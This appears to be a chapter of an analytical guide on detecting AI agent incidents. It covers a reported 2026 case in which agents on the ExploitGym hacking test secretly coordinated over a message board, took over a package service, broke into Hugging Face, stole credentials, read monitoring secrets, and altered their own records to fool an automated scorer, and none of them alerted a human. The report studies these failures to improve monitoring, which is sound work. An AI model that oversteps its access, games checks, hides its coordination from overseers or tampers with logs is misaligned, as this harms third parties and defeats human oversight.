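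A drill for the clinic would begin with a fault injected into a copy of the system at a time unknown to the staff. The alert goes through the normal channels and looks like any other. The person on call has to find the evidence, decide what to do and use the real controls, which for the drill act only on the copy. One manager knows about the drill, can end it at any moment, and makes sure genuine alerts still get through.

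Each time in the record tests a different part of the chain. Here is an invented drill in which the harm becomes irreversible after 45 minutes:

| Event | Time | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous state begins | 2.00 am | – |
| Detector raises an alert | 2.12 am | 12 |
| Deputy answers, after the manager does not | 2.29 am | 17 |
| Deputy decides to pause the group | 2.44 am | 15 |
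| Last agent stops | 2.51 am | 7 |

The detector caught the crisis, but the agents stopped six minutes too late. A better classifier might save a few of the first 12 minutes. Calling the manager and the deputy at the same time could save 15 minutes, but every alert would wake two people. The last seven minutes suggest that some agents finish their current task before they obey a pause, which the clinic would not have learned by testing the detector alone.

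Drills take up staff time, and if they happen too often, people may start to assume that every alert at night is another drill. They also produce few cases, so after twelve monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. The clinic should therefore keep the response times from every drill, including the successful ones, because an increase from 20 minutes in January to 40 in June is a warning even if both responses were fast enough.

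## How detection worked in real incidents

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and took credentials, private data and source code between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, its staff and monitoring tools had been picking up signs of trouble for almost two months.

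Two reports dated 26 August describe the incident. OpenAI's technical report covers April to late July and gives the times of many events to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that every removal that mattered to their conclusions is marked in the text.

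### How a test became an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. Some of the tasks probably had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that set. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up in their discussions. An operator with a list of unsolved tasks could watch runs on them more closely.

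The agents communicated through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI was not running such a check. Much of the agents' work on the board went into fooling this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

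The attack spread through the group within hours of starting. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined in. Some agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, because the results would help the rest. In the record of a single run, such an experiment could look like an ordinary failed task, and only the messages show its purpose.

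### The signals and the responses

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observes an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a scan of the internal network | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after the package service fails | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and rebuild it |
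| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders start to stop the runs that afternoon |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files match ones that Hugging Face has replaced | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

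The first message board had started on 12 May, when an agent asked for a file missing from its task. Staff noticed the board about two weeks later. OpenAI does not say what the team did after noticing it. Training continued, and the model that later drove the attack was trained in an environment where agents had a message board and a way onto the internet.

OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A detector that counted every unauthorised message would have shown little change, so operators should count serious cases separately.

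The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. It came less than 28 hours after agents gained administrator access to the package service. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. Two days later, agents were running their own commands inside the service.

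OpenAI doesn't explain that decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of the employees' reasoning, which makes it hard to judge whether they were careless or had poor information. The network scan may have looked normal to them because the test was of hacking skills. But ExploitGym's instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw, so the staff had a written limit to compare the scan with. Communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated was also a warning sign, whatever the test was about.

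Some press coverage makes the warnings sound clearer than they were. The summary of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. In OpenAI's account, the decision to let a run continue came a month later and concerned a different event. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is weaker than saying that they could have prevented the attack.

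Stopping that one evaluation would not have been enough, because the attack came from runs that started in July and relied on other weaknesses. An earlier response would have helped only if staff had also asked why isolated agents could communicate and had permanently closed the channel.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a harsher view. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, his lawsuit alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. The record of 27 June is likely to matter to these allegations.

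The alert on 5 July came nine days after the agents gained administrator access. They had used the package service so heavily that it failed, and responders discovered the takeover while repairing the service. Agents that made fewer requests might have kept their access for longer.

The rebuilt service soon produced another possible warning. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July it refused three attempts to reach outside addresses, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet through it again. The clinic's check for refused requests, which looks for a later attempt by another route, would have had 35 hours to run between the two events. OpenAI's timeline includes the refusals, so a record of them existed, but the report mentions no alert about them.

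### Eleven days without an alert

Agents posted the first message on the new board at 16:01 on 8 July. The next alert that OpenAI describes came at 12:03 on 19 July, 10 days and 20 hours later. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place between these two events. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation.

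The main board received an average of almost 600 messages and files an hour from its first evening to the end of 13 July. A detector for changes in message counts should have reacted quickly if anyone had used it to monitor that part of the package service.

Precision would also have been less of a problem than usual. The part of the service that held the main board contained about 20 million entries by 19 July, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues sampled the rest and estimated that fewer than 5 per cent looked like ordinary use. With so little harmless activity to flag by mistake, even a mediocre detector would have been right most of the time. The difficulty was knowing where to look, though some of OpenAI's staff had known since May that agents left messages in the package service.

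The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face. Agents were breaking into that infrastructure by then, and a security tool detected unusual account activity there. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They had also created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

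OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. In a drill with the same timeline, "last agent stops" would therefore be recorded as ten days after the alert.

OpenAI recognized the connection to Hugging Face only when the two companies compared findings. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account.

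Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask about its own data. If the two had compared addresses and accounts that day, they might have made the connection up to three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's address.

### Where the chain broke

A better classifier would have fixed only part of this chain. Part of the problem was missing data. Many research jobs used the same shared credential for the package service, so account records alone were not enough to distinguish one agent from another. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct the action times, and they checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part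 of the agent's activity. These gaps make it slower to work out which agent did what, but they don't explain why nobody noticed the board.

After 8 July, the main problem was that no detector raised a warning, even though the messages and the agents' written reasoning existed. OpenAI had used reasoning monitors for some time, but mostly on the coding agents its employees use and much less on research runs. Extending the monitors to research runs is a sensible remedy for this part of the failure.

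On 27 June, by contrast, the detector worked. People promptly investigated its alert and learned most of what they needed to know, but then misjudged it. More alerts of the same kind might not have changed their minds. OpenAI's new escalation rules address this problem more directly, because staff are now expected to pause an activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

Information also failed to reach decision-makers. The responders in June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the leaders responsible for the narrow repair in early July did not. A searchable list of past alerts, sorted by resource, might have been enough to inform them.

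Before 8 July, people had the important facts but did too little with them. After that date, OpenAI lacked a detector that covered the right runs. An operator who responds only by improving monitoring would not fix the earlier failure to act on known facts.

### Would OpenAI's present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity if it had been running in July, and would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

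The claim could be true even if the detector were fairly slow. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page a day earlier would have come at 04:38 on 10 July, more than 36 hours after the first message on the new board. That page would still have been useful. If staff had paused the runs within half an hour, as they are expected to under the new rules, the agents would have stopped more than four hours before one of them found the Hugging Face credentials that the group later used.

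A monitor could probably have caught the agents, because they wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). The size of the group would also have helped, because a monitor needed to flag only one agent to start an inquiry. If it had a 5 per cent chance of flagging each agent on the board, the chance of at least one alert among the 53 agents that posted in the first three hours would be 93 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵³). The true chance would be lower, since most of the agents ran on the same model and a monitor that missed one might well miss the others.

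Running more agents also produces more false alerts. OpenAI's experiments that week involved tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them did nothing wrong and the monitor paged staff about one harmless run in 1,000, staff would get 20 false pages. OpenAI publishes no false-alarm rate for the monitor, so readers can't tell whether its staff would have taken the decisive page seriously.

OpenAI also does not describe how it tested the claim. A fair replay would have to include harmless runs from the same week, because an agent properly doing a hacking test writes about attacks all the time.

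Hindsight may also inflate the monitor's measured recall, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved the recall of its retrospective reviews of old runs, which are separate from the monitor, but it does not say how much the monitor benefited from the same knowledge. To the extent that it did, catching this incident should not count towards the monitor's recall, just as catching the insulin run should not count towards the recall of a rule written after it.

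OpenAI similarly claims that, in preliminary experiments, Codex's auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company doesn't report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would have blocked.

Wijk and colleagues did not check any of these claims. They had agreed with OpenAI to leave out the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. An outside test would need the monitor, the records from July and a large sample of harmless runs.

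Whether such cooperation will continue is uncertain. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had helped investigate the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR. He says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but he believes it was for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents' reasoning. OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" and denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

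### Two accounts of the altered records

Agents on the board worked hard to change the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. The two reports differ on how far the agents succeeded.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents alter records? | They tried, but no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read | Yes, in places, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts |
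| How serious were the changes? | Models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with outputs and message logs | All the changes found were small tests; no sign that agents rewrote earlier entries |
| Whom did agents want to deceive? | Automated graders; little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers | The automated scorer; only rare and weak signs of wanting to avoid human notice |
| How openly did they do it? | Very explicitly in their reasoning | Explicitly, but a more ambitious change might leave no trace |

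Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts OpenAI had observed. Neither report resolves the question, which matters because the new monitoring depends on records that agents cannot falsify.

The count of 96 altered transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, is probably too low. Wijk and colleagues found them with an automated search that they know missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main board. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts, but many of them never did.

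Whichever account is right, an operator still has to compare transcripts with the network logs. Keeping the log out of the agents' reach protects existing entries but does not guarantee that new ones are true.

The investigation also shows the limits of language models as reviewers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reviewing agents overlooked data, reported differences that did not exist and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the reviewer did not make clear that an agent's misleading description of its own work was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the reviewers lied to them, but are not confident they would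 have noticed.

### No agent alerted a person

With so many agents involved, a single report to a human might have exposed the board. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered reporting what others were doing. They found ten hits, of which between three and six were real cases. None of those agents alerted anyone.

The agents' reasoning suggests why. Some did not consider reporting part of their task. Others thought they had no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. In at least one case, an agent that found an exposed private key called for urgent containment, but it posted the message to the board, which only the other agents read.

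The agents stayed silent despite having doubts about the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts occasionally changed what they did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulation. But most went ahead, sometimes reasoning that their task was impossible and that others were already taking part.

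Operators could make reporting easier by giving every agent a tool for messaging the on-call staff and instructions on when to use it. That might have helped the agents that saw no way to reach a person. It would not have helped with those that regarded the board as the proper authority, and nobody has tested how often agents in a group like this one would use such a tool. For now, operators should welcome reports from agents but not rely on getting them, and should not draw conclusions when none arrive.

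### Other incidents of 2026

The July incident is unusually well documented, but it was not the only one. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and they cite an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests.

According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unusual activity by its agents, though a notice does not necessarily mean the agents broke into anything. The company has acknowledged that its agents accessed US federal agency websites and an Australian health statistics portal, the site in the Medicare case.

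The table compares how some of these events were discovered. The attack on Hugging Face appears twice because the two companies detected it separately.

| Event | Several agents? | First signal | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|:---:|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | Yes | Scan of the internal network | OpenAI's security tool | Under 28 hours to the alert; 9 days until staff recognised the takeover |
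| Attack on Hugging Face, detected by the victim | Yes | Intrusion into its own systems | Hugging Face | About 2 days until it cut off access |
| Attack on Hugging Face, detected by OpenAI | Yes | Unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI's security tool, then its staff | 9 days until staff made the connection |
| Medicare website | No, one agent | A failed attempt to get access, then another route | OpenAI, which disclosed it in autumn | – |

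Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI knew about its own part in it. The victim of an attack may be better placed to detect it, because its own data and servers are at stake and its staff have no reason to think the intrusion is part of a test. The company that runs the agents has their reasoning and messages, which the victim lacks, but it first has to suspect the agents. A contact at each company for reports about agents would let the two companies combine their evidence sooner.

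Four rows are too few to estimate a typical delay, and two of them describe the same attack. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected, which have the longest delays. OpenAI expects its review of past agent activity to take months. If in October it finds an unauthorised run from May, that run will have gone unnoticed for about five months.

The review may also change what investigators believe about why the agents acted as they did. According to a 1 October report by the security company Asymmetric Security, cited by Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, OpenAI's agents tried to remove traces of their activity after accessing government websites without permission. In the July transcripts, agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer. If agents also tried to hide their visits to outside websites, operators have more reason to compare an agent's records with those of the sites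 it visited.
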